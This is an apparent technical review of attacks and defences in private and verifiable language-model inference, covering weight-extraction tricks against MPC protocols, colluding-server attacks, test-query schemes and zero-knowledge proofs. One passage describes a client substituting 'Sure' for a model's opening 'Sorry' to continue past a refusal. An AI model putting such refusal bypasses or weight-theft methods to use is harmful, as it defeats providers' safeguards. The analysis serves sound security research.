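Share-shifting should work on GELU almost unchanged. Like ReLU, GELU returns nearly zero for very negative inputs and nearly the input itself for large positive ones. If a hidden value is −1 and the client adds 10, GELU receives 9 and returns 9, with an error far too small for any protocol to represent. The client then subtracts 10, and the next layer receives −1 instead of the −0.16 an honest run would give. Chen and Fan made this argument for swish, which approaches its input more slowly and would return 8.999.

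Their attack on labels may lose some precision, though, because it relies on finding the point where two shifts stop cancelling, and with a smooth function they stop gradually.

Softmax never passes its input through unchanged, but the client can control its output. Suppose a token's attention scores for two earlier tokens are 1 and 2, which softmax turns into weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If the client adds 20 to the first score, the weights become very close to 1 and 0. The client now knows the weights without having seen the scores, so attention becomes another linear layer. By changing its share of the result, the client can also turn the weights into any other values, including 0 and 0, which switches the attention step off.

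Layer normalisation is a bigger obstacle. It subtracts the average of a token's hidden values and divides by their spread, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the output. The client can instead add a large known pattern. For example, if the hidden values are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the client adds 100, −100, 100 and −100, the output is 1.005, −1.000, 0.995 and −1.000, ignoring the learned scale and offset. Without the hidden 1, it would have been 1, −1, 1 and −1. These small differences are nearly proportional to the hidden value, so the step is now almost linear, but the signal has shrunk to 0.005, which is only about 20 rounding steps with 12 binary places.

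In some models the client could avoid most of this. Transformers add the input of each step to its output, so hidden values still pass through a step that the client has switched off. GPT-2 has only one layer normalisation on this direct path, at the end. BERT, a model for classifying text, has one after every step, so the rounding errors would build up quickly.

The client would also learn less from each query than the number of scores suggests. GPT-2 returns about 50,000 scores, one for each possible next token, but computes them all from 768 hidden values, so at most 768 are independent. For GPT-2's 124 million parameters, the formula from the attack on image classifiers gives about 161,000 queries. BumbleBee, a semi-honest two-party protocol, takes 124 seconds for a 64-token prompt, so running the queries one after another would take about 230 days, though shorter prompts would be faster.

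No one appears to have published a demonstration of share-shifting on a transformer. Li and colleagues extracted GPT-2 by exploiting a different weakness, the shuffled activations that the protocol reveals to every client. The case for GELU and softmax is strong even without an experiment, since it follows from the formulas. It is less clear whether the signal would survive rounding through a dozen or more layers.

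### Hidden states that match no text

Some faster designs give the client a new way to cheat through the input. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that adapts an open model using private data. If training changes only the last layers, the first layers stay public, and the client can run them on its own computer without cryptography. The private protocol then begins at the first private layer. Making half of a model's 26 layers public roughly halved the time and communication. Together with other changes to the model, this made inference 3.6 to 11.3 times faster.

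The private protocol now receives a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers for each token, instead of the tokens. Rathee and colleagues point out that a malicious client can enter a state that no text would produce, and that this might help it learn the weights.

Possible hidden states far outnumber possible token sequences, even for six tokens, although they say the reverse in a footnote. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 2⁹⁰ sequences of six tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter model they tested, the hidden state for six tokens contains 19,200 numbers of 16 bits each, which allows 2³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ different states. Almost every state a client could enter therefore matches no text.

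This freedom helps a cheating client, who can change one number slightly and measure the slope of the scores, as in black-box attacks on ReLU networks. Nobody seems to have tried this on a transformer, which is far larger than the networks those attacks have extracted.

Malicious security in the private part would not prevent it, because there the hidden state counts as the client's own input.

### Tokens the model did not write

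A client can cheat in a second way because language models generate text one token at a time. The client receives a token, runs the public layers on it and submits the resulting hidden state as input to the next round. A malicious client can submit the hidden state for a different token. If the model begins its answer with "Sorry", for example, the client can continue as if it had begun with "Sure".

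This substitution probably reveals little about the weights, because a client that controls the whole prompt could get the same continuation honestly by sending a new prompt that ends in "Sure". It matters more if the company adds its own text to every prompt, or marks where the client's words end and the model's begin, because the client can then write in a place reserved for the model. It may also save the client from paying for a new prompt.

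Rathee and colleagues propose closing both openings as follows:

1. With the prompt, the client sends a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden state comes from a real sequence of tokens of the right length.
2. Along with each new token, the protocol gives the client a commitment that fixes the token without revealing it, and the random number that opens the commitment.
3. When the client enters the hidden state for that token, it proves that the state matches the token in the commitment.
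4. If a proof fails, the protocol aborts.

The server needs the commitment but not the random number, so it can check the proof without learning the token. It must get the commitment from the protocol, not from the client, because a cheating client could send a commitment to "Sure". The client learns nothing from an abort, because it already knows whether its proof is false.

The security definition also changes so that the trusted party in the ideal world remembers each token it produced and stops if the client returns a different one. As in Muse, the simulator uses the client's zero-knowledge proofs to recover its input.

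The difficulty is that these proofs are large. The first must cover every public layer, which in the 26-layer example means 13 layers of a 3-billion-parameter model. Later ones must also account for earlier tokens, because attention in the public layers uses them. Rathee and colleagues give no measurements for the proofs, and the proofs could easily use up the time saved by making layers public. The fix also needs a maliciously secure protocol for the private layers.

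### Three servers instead of two parties

*Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, describes such a protocol with only two parties as still an open challenge, and uses three servers instead. The company splits its weights among the servers, the client does the same with its input, and the servers run the model together. The protocol tolerates one malicious server, and the honest servers abort if they detect cheating.

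Each secret becomes three random-looking parts, and each server holds two of them. Modulo 100, the number 7 could become 62, 20 and 25, which sum to 107:

| Server | Parts it holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62 and 20 |
| 2 | 20 and 25 |
| 3 | 25 and 62 |

If a server changes a share from 20 to 30, the change is detected because another server also holds that share. The client isn't one of the three servers and holds no share of any hidden value after handing over its input, so it has nothing to change. The servers should still compare their copies of the input shares, since a client could send mismatched ones.

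Most of the extra work goes into comparing numbers, which softmax needs to find the highest score. The servers turn each comparison into a search for a zero. For every bit, they subtract the second number's bit from the first's, add 1, and add the number of higher bits in which the two numbers differ:

| Bit worth | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second number, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
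| Result | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the first number is smaller, exactly one result is zero. Otherwise, no result is zero. For example, 7 and 5 give 1, 1, 2 and 2.

To test whether a result is zero, two servers add a secret offset to it and reveal the sum. They also hold keys to a shared function that returns 1 at the offset and 0 everywhere else, so evaluating it at the sum gives 1 only if the result was zero. This is a form of the function secret sharing used in CRISP, which relied on an outside party to create the keys. In Mosformer, the third server creates them, and the other two check that the function returns 1 at the promised input and nowhere else. The servers rotate roles so that every pair makes the comparison, and a MAC check at the end catches altered results.

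The servers compute GELU, division and square roots with look-up tables. A table covering every 32-bit number would need over four billion entries, so the servers first scale the input. To find 1/250, for example, they could divide 250 by 1,000, look up 1/0.25 = 4, and divide the result by 1,000 to get 0.004. Scaling keeps the table for division below 4,096 entries.

### Figures for BERT and GPT-2

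Cheng and colleagues measured one run of BERT on 128 tokens and one of GPT-2 on 64, over a fast local network:

| | BERT online | BERT preprocessing | BERT data | GPT-2 online | GPT-2 preprocessing | GPT-2 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee, semi-honest, two parties | 185 s | none | 6.4 GB | 124 s | none | 2.8 GB |
| Mosformer without its checks | 20 s | 323 s | 41.6 GB | 10 s | 160 s | 20.6 GB |
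| Mosformer with its checks | 59 s | 548 s | 72.0 GB | 39 s | 274 s | 36.7 GB |

Mosformer's online phase is about three times as fast as BumbleBee's, despite the stronger protection. With preprocessing included, Mosformer takes 3.3 times as long for BERT and 2.5 times as long for GPT-2.

One published comparison is too favourable to Mosformer, the system by Cheng and colleagues. They claim it needs up to 2.7 times less communication than semi-honest two-party systems on GPT-2. That figure fits their measurements only if it includes the preprocessing of SHAFT, one of those systems, but not Mosformer's. With preprocessing included for both, Mosformer sends about 4.4 times as much data as SHAFT.

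Comparing Mosformer with and without its checks gives the fairest measure of the overhead the protection adds. The checks raise the total time by about 80%. Most of the data travels between the servers, so a customer with a slow connection would hardly notice the traffic. Accuracy drops only slightly, with perplexity on GPT-2 rising from 37.5 to 38.4, and the model needs no retraining.

### What the company has to trust

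Any two of the three servers together hold all three shares of every weight, so two operators who pool their data can recover the complete model and the customer's input. They can do this while following the protocol, so no check would detect it. In a two-party protocol, however, the weights never leave the company, even as shares.

The company can't solve this problem by running some of the servers itself. If it runs one, the other two operators can still rebuild the weights. If it runs two, it can read every customer's input. A customer could run one of the servers to protect its own data, but it could then collude with the third operator to rebuild the weights.

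The company therefore needs at least two outside operators that it trusts not to collude with each other, even under pressure from customers, competitors or governments. Renting three machines from one cloud provider would not meet that condition. Relying on outside operators may suit a group of hospitals or banks that already share infrastructure. But a company whose main asset is its model would be replacing the risk of a cheating client with the risk of collusion between operators, which it cannot monitor.

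### The price of a token

Each run of GPT-2 produces one new token, so Mosformer's figures amount to about five minutes per token, including preprocessing, for a model with 124 million parameters. Protocols that reuse work from earlier tokens could be faster.

The published running times for larger models come from semi-honest protocols. Das and colleagues report that BumbleBee, a two-party protocol, takes 832 seconds to generate one token from a 7-billion-parameter model, and that PUMA, which uses three servers, takes 164 seconds for each token after the first. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes for PUMA, probably because that figure includes processing the prompt. The largest model that any conventional cryptographic protocol has run in full has 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024.

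*SMASH*, by Lv, Zhang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026), presents a later maliciously secure protocol for language models. Das and colleagues class it as a hybrid of homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation, but their estimates of cost per token include no maliciously secure system. As a rough guide, if malicious security added 80% to PUMA's time, as it does in Mosformer, each token would take about five minutes and a 200-token answer about 16 hours.

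## Dishonest compute servers: false results and leaked weights

Muse, SIMC and CRISP check only the client's messages, so they don't protect the client against a cheating server. Such a server might return worthless answers, use a worse model than advertised, or try to learn the client's data. If the model's owner rents computing power from another company, that company's server can also leak the owner's weights.

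### What a trusted party would allow

Even full malicious security doesn't rule out all false results, because the server may choose its own weights. For example, it could set them all to zero and use the last layer's biases to return arbitrary scores.

| What the server does | Would the trusted party allow it? |
|---|---|
| Supplies a badly trained model | Yes, because the weights are the server's own input |
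| Returns random answers | Yes, if it may supply new weights for each query |
| Changes the weights partway through a batch that should use one model | No |
| Chooses weights that hide a private fact about the client in the score | Yes, but the server benefits only if it sees the score |
| Corrupts a garbled circuit so that it fails for some inputs | No |
| Returns anything but the model's output, as a rented server | No, because a rented server has no input of its own |

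In a two-party protocol such as Delphi, the client knows the size of every layer, so the server can't save computing time by secretly running a smaller network. It can still avoid the expense of training a good network by using a poorly trained one of the same size.

### Scores that carry a second answer

A server can also choose weights that make an accurate answer reveal something else about the client. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) describes how to do this with two classifiers, one for the advertised task and one for a private attribute. Suppose each classifier returns 0 or 1, and the service returns 0.8 times the first answer plus 0.2 times the second. The possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A client who treats any score above 0.5 as "yes" gets the right answer to the advertised task, while a server that sees the score can work out both answers.

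On artificial data where the two attributes were unrelated, this method got both right every time. The same trick works within a single ordinary network. In experiments on photographs of faces, a smile detector's score also revealed whether the person was white. Inspecting the weights may not expose the trick. These networks tend to give less confident scores than normal ones, but the server can reduce the difference by accepting a few more errors on the hidden attribute.

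In Delphi only the client gets the score, so the server learns nothing unless the client passes it on. The client might have to, for example if an insurer requires a fraud score. Sending only "yes" or "no" instead of the score would largely solve the problem, because an accurate one-bit answer can't also encode an unrelated attribute.

### The Silver Platter attack

Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, consider a model owner who rents a server but doesn't want it to see the weights. The system they attack uses multi-key encryption, in which a ciphertext can depend on two people's keys, and reading it takes a partial decryption from each. It works as follows:

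1. The client encrypts its input, the owner encrypts the weights, and the server receives both.
2. The server computes the model's output on the ciphertexts. The result is under both keys, and the server sends it to the client and the owner.
3. The owner partially decrypts the result and sends this to the client, who adds its own partial decryption and reads the answer.

In the Silver Platter attack, the server colludes with the client. In step 2, it converts the encrypted weights to a ciphertext under both keys and returns that instead of the result. The owner can't see what the ciphertext contains, so it partially decrypts the weights as usual, and the client reads them.

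The client gets exact weights without solving any equations. If each ciphertext holds 1,024 numbers, a model with 32,768 parameters takes 32 queries, and ResNet-18, with 11.7 million parameters, would take about 11,400. The server's operator should find it easy to get a dishonest client, because the operator can sign up as a customer.

The owner can't prevent this by looking at the result before releasing it, because an honest client's result is private. A dishonest owner could also ask the server to return the client's input instead of the result, and then read the input.

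### Tricking the owner into decrypting its own weights

A client can do something similar without a colluding server if it does the computing itself. In *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the owner encrypts a few important neurons in the early layers and sends the client the whole network, mostly unencrypted. The client runs the encrypted part on its own input, multiplies the results by a secret random number, and sends them to the owner. The owner decrypts and returns them, and the client divides by the random number and runs the remaining layers unencrypted.

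A cheating client sends the encrypted weights instead. If a weight is 3 and the random number is 7, the owner decrypts 21, which looks like any other masked result, and returns it. The client divides by 7 to recover the weight. In both attacks, the owner unknowingly helps decrypt its own model. Silver Platter needs a dishonest server because only the server holds the encrypted weights, whereas PrivDNN gives them to every client.

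PrivDNN assumes semi-honest parties, but Ren and colleagues propose a defence against this attack. Before returning the decrypted numbers, the owner passes them through a small convolution with secret weights, which lowers accuracy by at most 0.1%. Ren and colleagues argue that a client can't work out these weights because retraining the convolution produces different ones each time.

This doesn't seem to be enough. The client can encrypt any numbers, so it can send a grid containing a single 1 surrounded by zeros. A 5 × 5 convolution turns this grid into a copy of the convolution's 25 weights, which the client can then use to undo the convolution. Changing the secret weights for every request wouldn't help, because one request can carry a batch of thousands of images. The client can use one image's place for the test grid and the others for the weights it wants to steal.

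The owner can cheat in PrivDNN too, by replacing an encrypted filter with one that copies its input, so that the client sends back something close to its original image. Ren and colleagues answer that the client's random number hides the image and that the client would notice the drop in accuracy. But the client uses one random number for a whole channel, which changes the image's brightness and leaves its content visible. An owner that tampered with only one filter might also lose very little accuracy. In their experiments, two known methods failed to reconstruct images from the masked values, but Ren and colleagues assumed that the owner followed the protocol.

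### Fusion: questions with known answers

A client can test a server by sending it queries whose answers the client already knows. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a check that works with existing semi-honest protocols. The client makes several copies of each of its inputs, adds public samples with known labels, shuffles everything, and runs each item as a separate private query. It accepts the results if the model labels enough of the public samples correctly, for example 95%, and all copies of each input get the same answer.

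Suppose the client has two inputs, makes two copies of each, and adds two public samples. To get one false answer accepted, a server that alters individual queries must alter both copies of one input in the same way and leave the rest alone. It can choose 15 different pairs from six queries, and two of them work, so it escapes with probability 2/15, or about 13%. With *R* inputs, *B* copies of each and *T* public samples, the probability is

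*R* ÷ C(*RB* + *T*, *B*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Dong and colleagues prove that falsifying more than one input never improves the server's chances, as long as *T* is at least *B*. The last two rows below use their settings, and the first applies the formula to a client with a single input.

| Inputs | Copies of each | Public samples | Queries per answer | Chance that one false answer escapes |
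|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 109 | 1 in 4.3 trillion |
| 8 | 8 | 100 | 20.5 | 1 in 1.4 trillion |
| 512 | 5 | 100 | 5.2 | 1 in 2.2 trillion |

The formula slightly understates the server's chance of escaping detection, because it assumes that the server gets every public sample right. If the model normally gets 99 of the 100 right and the client accepts 95, the server can spoil four and still pass. With eight inputs, it could then alter 12 queries and escape if they were all eight copies of one input and any four public samples. This raises its chance to only about 1 in 17 billion.

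Most of Fusion's overhead comes from the extra queries. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, Fusion used 10.1 gigabytes and took 8.7 minutes per answer with a batch of 512 inputs over a long-distance connection. CrypTFlow2, which lacks Fusion's checks, used 26.7 gigabytes and took 10.2 minutes. This comparison favors Fusion because Dong and colleagues ran it on Cheetah, a much faster protocol than CrypTFlow2. Fusion requires about 5.2 times the resources of Cheetah alone. With eight inputs, each answer used 39.9 gigabytes and took 34 minutes. A patient with one scan would have to run 109 queries.

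Fusion is much more efficient than general protocols with malicious security. On a small speech-recognition network, it ran 48 times as fast as LevioSA, one such protocol, and used 1/31 as much communication.

### Servers that can recognise a test

The odds above assume the server picks which queries to falsify without knowing their contents. But the server also supplies the model, whose output depends on those contents. If the server uses the same bad model for every query, all copies of an input get the same wrong answer, so only the public samples can expose the bad model.

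A dishonest server can prepare for tests that use public data. For example, it could train a network to memorise the well-known collections of chest X-rays and guess on everything else. This network would pass the test but be useless to a hospital. A hospital could avoid the problem by testing with its own labelled scans, which the server has never seen, but many clients have no such data.

Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, show that this kind of check can fail badly by attacking vADDG, a scheme for computing a keyed scrambling function on encrypted inputs. vADDG mixes copies and known answers as Fusion does, with 105 inputs, 11 copies of each and 10 tests. Its designers intended a cheating server to go undetected with a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁰.

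In the attack, the server checks under encryption whether five chosen bits of an input are all 1, and falsifies the output if they are. It never learns which inputs these are. About one input in 32 qualifies, and all copies of an input get the same treatment. The server succeeds if none of the 10 tests qualifies and at least one of the 105 real inputs does:

(31/32)¹⁰ × (1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁵) = 0.702.

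It therefore escapes detection about 70% of the time, and extra copies don't help. Cheon and Jang calculate that vADDG would need 14,196 tests to reach its intended security against a server that can check eight bits at once.

A server could do the same against Fusion by training a model to give wrong answers whenever an input has some unusual feature, though nobody appears to have tried this. If 1% of inputs have the feature, 100 public samples will contain about one, and the client can't distinguish that error from an ordinary mistake. In a batch of 512, about five real inputs would get false answers. If only one input in 10,000 has the feature, there is a 99% chance that none of the public samples has it, so the server is even less likely to be caught.

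Fusion therefore gives good evidence that a model is roughly accurate on data like the public samples, but it can't guarantee that any individual answer is correct. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise. With 100 samples and a threshold of 95%, a model that is 93% accurate passes about 29% of the time, and an honest server with a 97% accurate model fails about 8% of the time.

Fusion also checks only the results, not what the server learns. A server that corrupts a garbled circuit can read private values and still return the right answer. Dong and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend building on protocols such as Cheetah, which use no garbled circuits. But their security proof assumes the underlying protocol is already safe against a malicious server, which a semi-honest proof does not establish.

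### SONNI: tests hidden inside a ciphertext

SONNI is Sperling and Kulkarni's defence against Silver Platter. It hides tests alongside the client's data in the same ciphertext, which has many slots that each hold a number.

1. The client encrypts its input, leaves a few slots empty, and sends the ciphertext to the owner.
2. The owner puts secret random test inputs in the empty slots. It shuffles the slots, shuffles the encrypted weights to match, and sends everything to the server. For the test slots it uses the weights of a made-up function.
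3. The server computes on all the slots without knowing which are tests, and returns the result.
4. The owner multiplies every slot by a secret random number and helps the client decrypt. The client sees only masked numbers.
5. The client sends the owner a hash of the masked test results. If it matches the owner's own calculation, the owner reveals the random numbers, and the client can recover its answer.

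A server that returns the weights in every slot gets the tests wrong, so the owner never reveals the random numbers. With two tests among 1,024 slots, a server must guess where both tests are to overwrite all the other slots without failing a test, and its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 523,776.

A more patient server can replace just one slot per query. It escapes unless it hits a test, so its chance is 1,022/1,024, or 99.8%. Sperling and Kulkarni argue that this is still safe because the server has to succeed many times. Stealing *k* weights undetected has a probability of at most

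(*d* ÷ (*d* + *m*))^*k*,

where *d* is the number of ordinary slots and *m* the number of tests. For 32,768 weights and two tests, this is 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸.

That figure is the chance of stealing the whole model without failing a check. On average, the thieves would have 511 weights when the first check failed. SONNI specifies only that the owner aborts that run. If the owner does nothing more, the thieves can carry on and collect all the weights in about 32,800 queries, with about 64 failed checks.

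The owner could stop using the server after one failure, but it can't tell whether the server or the client cheated. A malicious client could send a false hash to get an honest server blacklisted, and Sperling and Kulkarni leave this problem open. They expect the risk of losing business to deter a server company. Aumann and Lindell (2009) formalised this kind of reasoning as security against covert adversaries, which guarantees only that honest parties detect cheating with good probability. A 0.2% chance of detection per theft, with no way to identify the culprit, is a weak deterrent. Using 512 tests would raise the chance to 50% but take up half the ciphertext.

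Two tests take up only 0.2% of the slots. The shuffling adds work for the owner on every query, but Sperling and Kulkarni give no running times. SONNI also can't yet handle computations that rotate the slots, and many methods for multiplying matrices under encryption require these rotations.

### Finding hidden tests without decrypting them

SONNI assumes that a server can't treat tests differently from real inputs if it can't read the slots. Cheon and Jang disprove this assumption for a similar scheme from *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (2022), in which the client fills half the slots with copies of its input and the other half with secret test values. The 2022 paper argues that a server can cheat undetected with only negligible probability.

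Suppose the slots contain 4, 9, 9 and 7, where 9 is the client's input. The server can compare the slots under encryption and produce an encrypted 0, 1, 1, 0 that marks the copies. It multiplies a false result by these marks and the correct result by the opposite marks (1, 0, 0, 1), then adds the two. This gives the client a false answer while still passing the tests, although the server never learns which slots were which. With 64 slots, the dishonest computation took about 24 minutes on one processor thread, compared with 2.5 seconds for the honest one. The attack always works if the encryption allows a long enough computation.

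SONNI looks even easier to attack this way, because the client colludes with the server and can choose its input to help. Suppose the client puts 1,000 in every slot and the test inputs lie between −1 and 1. The server squares each slot and divides by a million, which gives 1 in the client's slots and at most 0.000001 in the test slots. It multiplies these numbers by the encrypted weights and adds the products to the correct results. The test results barely change, and the protocol has to round them anyway to allow for small encryption errors. The client subtracts the results of an honest run on the same input to get the weights.

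This attack is untested, and the owner could make it harder by choosing test inputs from a wider range. But adding more tests wouldn't help, because the server answers all of them correctly. Cryptographic proofs avoid this weakness by checking the computation itself instead of a sample of its results.

The hash in step 5 creates a separate risk for the client if the owner and the server collude. The server can put one of the client's private numbers in a test slot, so that the client includes it in the hash. The owner can then find the number by trying every possible value, because it knows the random multipliers and the other test results. If the rounded number has a million possible values, an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second. Sperling and Kulkarni say that the owner would have to break the hash function to learn the number, but this search doesn't require that. The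 owner would learn far less if the protocol revealed only whether the two results matched.

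## Proofs that the server ran the promised model

In verifiable inference, each answer comes with evidence that the promised model produced it. The strongest evidence is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the client that the server did a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it. A proof covers every step behind one answer, whereas test queries planted among real ones only sample the server's behaviour.

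Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, describe the procedure for language models:

1. The server computes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them, and publishes it. It does this once per model.
2. For each query, the server computes the output and a proof that the committed weights give this output on this input.
3. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. It never needs the weights.

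The server can build a commitment with a Merkle tree. It hashes each block of weights, then hashes pairs of these hashes, and continues until one final hash remains. Changing any weight changes the final hash. To reveal one block out of a million, the server sends the block and 20 hashes, from which the client can recompute the final hash. Sun and colleagues use elliptic curves instead. For a model with 13 billion parameters, their commitment took about 16 minutes to compute and was 11 megabytes.

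### Sum-check on a matrix product

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Take the earlier first-layer weights, [[2, −1], [1, 3]], without biases, and suppose the server applies them to two inputs at once. It reports these results:

| | Input (1, 3) | Input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | −1 | 3 |
| Unit B | 10 | 5 |

The client can't repeat the multiplication, because it doesn't have the weights. It instead combines the four results into one number, using random multipliers. Suppose it draws −2 and 3 for the units, and −1 and 2 for the inputs (each pair adds up to 1). The combined result is

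−2 × (−1 × −1 + 2 × 3) + 3 × (−1 × 10 + 2 × 5) = −14.

If the results are correct, combining the weights and the inputs first must give the same number. The combined weights are −2 × (2, −1) + 3 × (1, 3) = (−1, 11), and the combined inputs are −1 × (1, 3) + 2 × (2, 1) = (3, −1). Multiplying them pairwise and adding gives −3 − 11 = −14.

The client can work out the 3 and the −1, but not the −1 and the 11. Sum-check lets the server prove the total anyway, by reducing a claim about a whole sum to a claim about a single point. The server draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line −1 + 12*t* gives the combined weights at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, and 3 − 4*t* gives the combined inputs. The server sends their product:

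*g*(*t*) = (−1 + 12*t*)(3 − 4*t*) = −3 + 40*t* − 48*t*².

The client checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = −14. It then picks a random *t*, say 2, and finds that *g*(2) = −115. The inputs' line equals −5 at 2, so the weights' line must equal 23. The value of the weights' line at 2 is a known combination of the four committed weights, 2 × 2 − 4 × (−1) − 3 × 1 + 6 × 3, and the server uses its commitment to prove that this combination equals 23. In a zero-knowledge version, random masks hide the polynomial and the 23 from the client.

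Suppose the server had reported 11 instead of 10. The combined result would be −17, but the true polynomial adds up to −14, so the server would have to send a false one, such as −3 + 37*t* − 48*t*². At *t* = 2 this gives −121, so the server would pass the check only if the committed weights combined to 24.2. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at two points at most, and real systems draw *t* from such a large range that it almost certainly won't be one of them.

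A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. Sun and colleagues note that the server does less work for this proof than for the multiplication itself. To cover a whole network, the proof starts at the output and works backwards. Each layer's check leaves a claim about that layer's input, which is checked against the layer before it, until only claims about the prompt and the committed weights remain. The server can derive the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can send the whole proof at once and anyone can check it later.

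### Lookup tables for the non-linear steps

Sum-check only handles additions and multiplications. For ReLU, both sides agree on a table of valid input-output pairs, and the server proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Take a table for inputs from −2 to 2. The client draws a random number, say 10, and turns each pair (*x*, *y*) into *x* + 10*y*, so the five rows become −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. If the hidden values are −1, 2 and −1, the correct pairs become −1, 22 and −1. The server commits to how often it used each row: 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1 times. The client then draws another random number, say 3, and the server proves that

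1/(3 − 1) + 1/(3 + 22) + 1/(3 − 1) = 2/(3 − 1) + 1/(3 + 22).

A false pair such as (−1, 1) becomes 9 and adds 1/12 to the left side. The server has already fixed its counts, so the two sides would be equal only by chance.

A table for a function with many possible inputs would be enormous. For the exponentials in softmax, Sun and colleagues split the exponent into digits. Because e^−3.7 equals e^−3 × e^−0.7, two tables with ten entries each can replace one with a hundred. For division, Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, have the server supply the rounded answer and prove that the number being divided lies in the range that gives that answer. To show that 17 ÷ 5 rounds to 3, for example, the server proves that 17 lies between 12.5 and 17.5.

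This arithmetic is modulo a prime, which lets a server cheat in two ways. Modulo 101, the fractions from 101 copies of the same false pair add up to zero, so the check doesn't detect them. The server could also substitute 137 for 36, because they are equal modulo 101. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a 31-bit prime for speed and has to prevent both. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times the prime, so Sable splits them into groups smaller than the prime. It also proves that no intermediate result is large enough to wrap round.

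### Costs from 2021 to 2026

Liu, Xie and Zhang proved the output of an image classifier with 15 million parameters in 88.3 seconds, 1,264 times as fast as earlier schemes (*zkCNN*, 2021). Three years later, Sun and colleagues proved the output of a model almost 900 times as large. Anthropic introduced FlashProve, the system with the largest model in the table, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg gives its speed and proof size, and 杨 gives its checking time in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026).

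| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN, 2021 | VGG16, 15 million parameters | 88.3 s for one image | 341 kB | 0.06 s |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 188 kB | 3.95 s |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million | 21.8 s for 32 tokens | 101 kB | 0.35 s |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
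| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 s |

Some of the progress comes from hardware. zkGPT ran on a 16-core processor, while the three language-model systems around it in the table each used a single data-centre graphics processor, though not all of the same generation. FlashProve's figure is an average over batches of 24 requests, so a client would wait nearly four minutes for its proof.

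Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens in Sable's serving engine, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. For zkLLM, proving probably took thousands of times as long as running the model, since the graphics processor it used could have run the model on 2,048 tokens in well under a second.

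Most of the overhead comes from outside the matrix products. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that a prover works with integers of 31 to 256 bits instead of the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers that AI chips are built for, and has to account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. In zkGPT, the lookups took 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds.

zkLLM could cover a whole 2,000-token answer with one proof that takes about 13 minutes, plus a check that each token follows from the model's predictions. The server commits to its weights only once, and a single pass over the finished text gives the model's prediction at every position. Some published estimates make these proofs look much less practical than they are. *DiFR* (2025), for example, repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving for an answer of this length.

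The server could also prove only a sample of its answers. Qu and colleagues suggest that regulators query a service anonymously and demand proofs of the answers. If a server had to prove one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after it had sent the answers, a 50-fold overhead for each proof would add about 5% to its computing. A server that used a model that needed less computing for a tenth of its answers would fail about one check in ten.

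Xia and colleagues also list a company, Attestable, which claims 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, compared with Sable's 44. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of 12 August, Attestable had not said which proof system it uses. Outsiders therefore can't assess whether a false proof could pass.

### The model that the proof describes

A proof needs an exactly defined computation, and ordinary floating-point inference isn't one. Its rounding depends on the order of additions, which can change with the number of queries the server processes together. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the original model with an integer version, which the server has to run instead.

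This changes the answers somewhat. When both versions always choose the most likely token, Sable's Qwen2.5 agrees with the original at 86.3% of positions. The difference in usefulness seems smaller, because many of the disagreements are between nearly equal alternatives. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

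*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead aims to prove that unmodified production software computed its responses correctly, including the floating-point arithmetic and random sampling. This is still very slow: one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

The systems also differ in how much of an answer they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the preceding text. An optional mode checks every token against a looser standard, but it doesn't check random sampling or detect whether the server cut the reply short. Sable checks every generated token, the decision to stop, and random sampling, using a seed that the client helps determine.

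But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals entries at new positions in an encoded copy of the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough entries for a client to recover every weight by solving linear equations. At 1,000 queries a day, an honest-looking customer could extract a 32-billion-parameter model in 19 days. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

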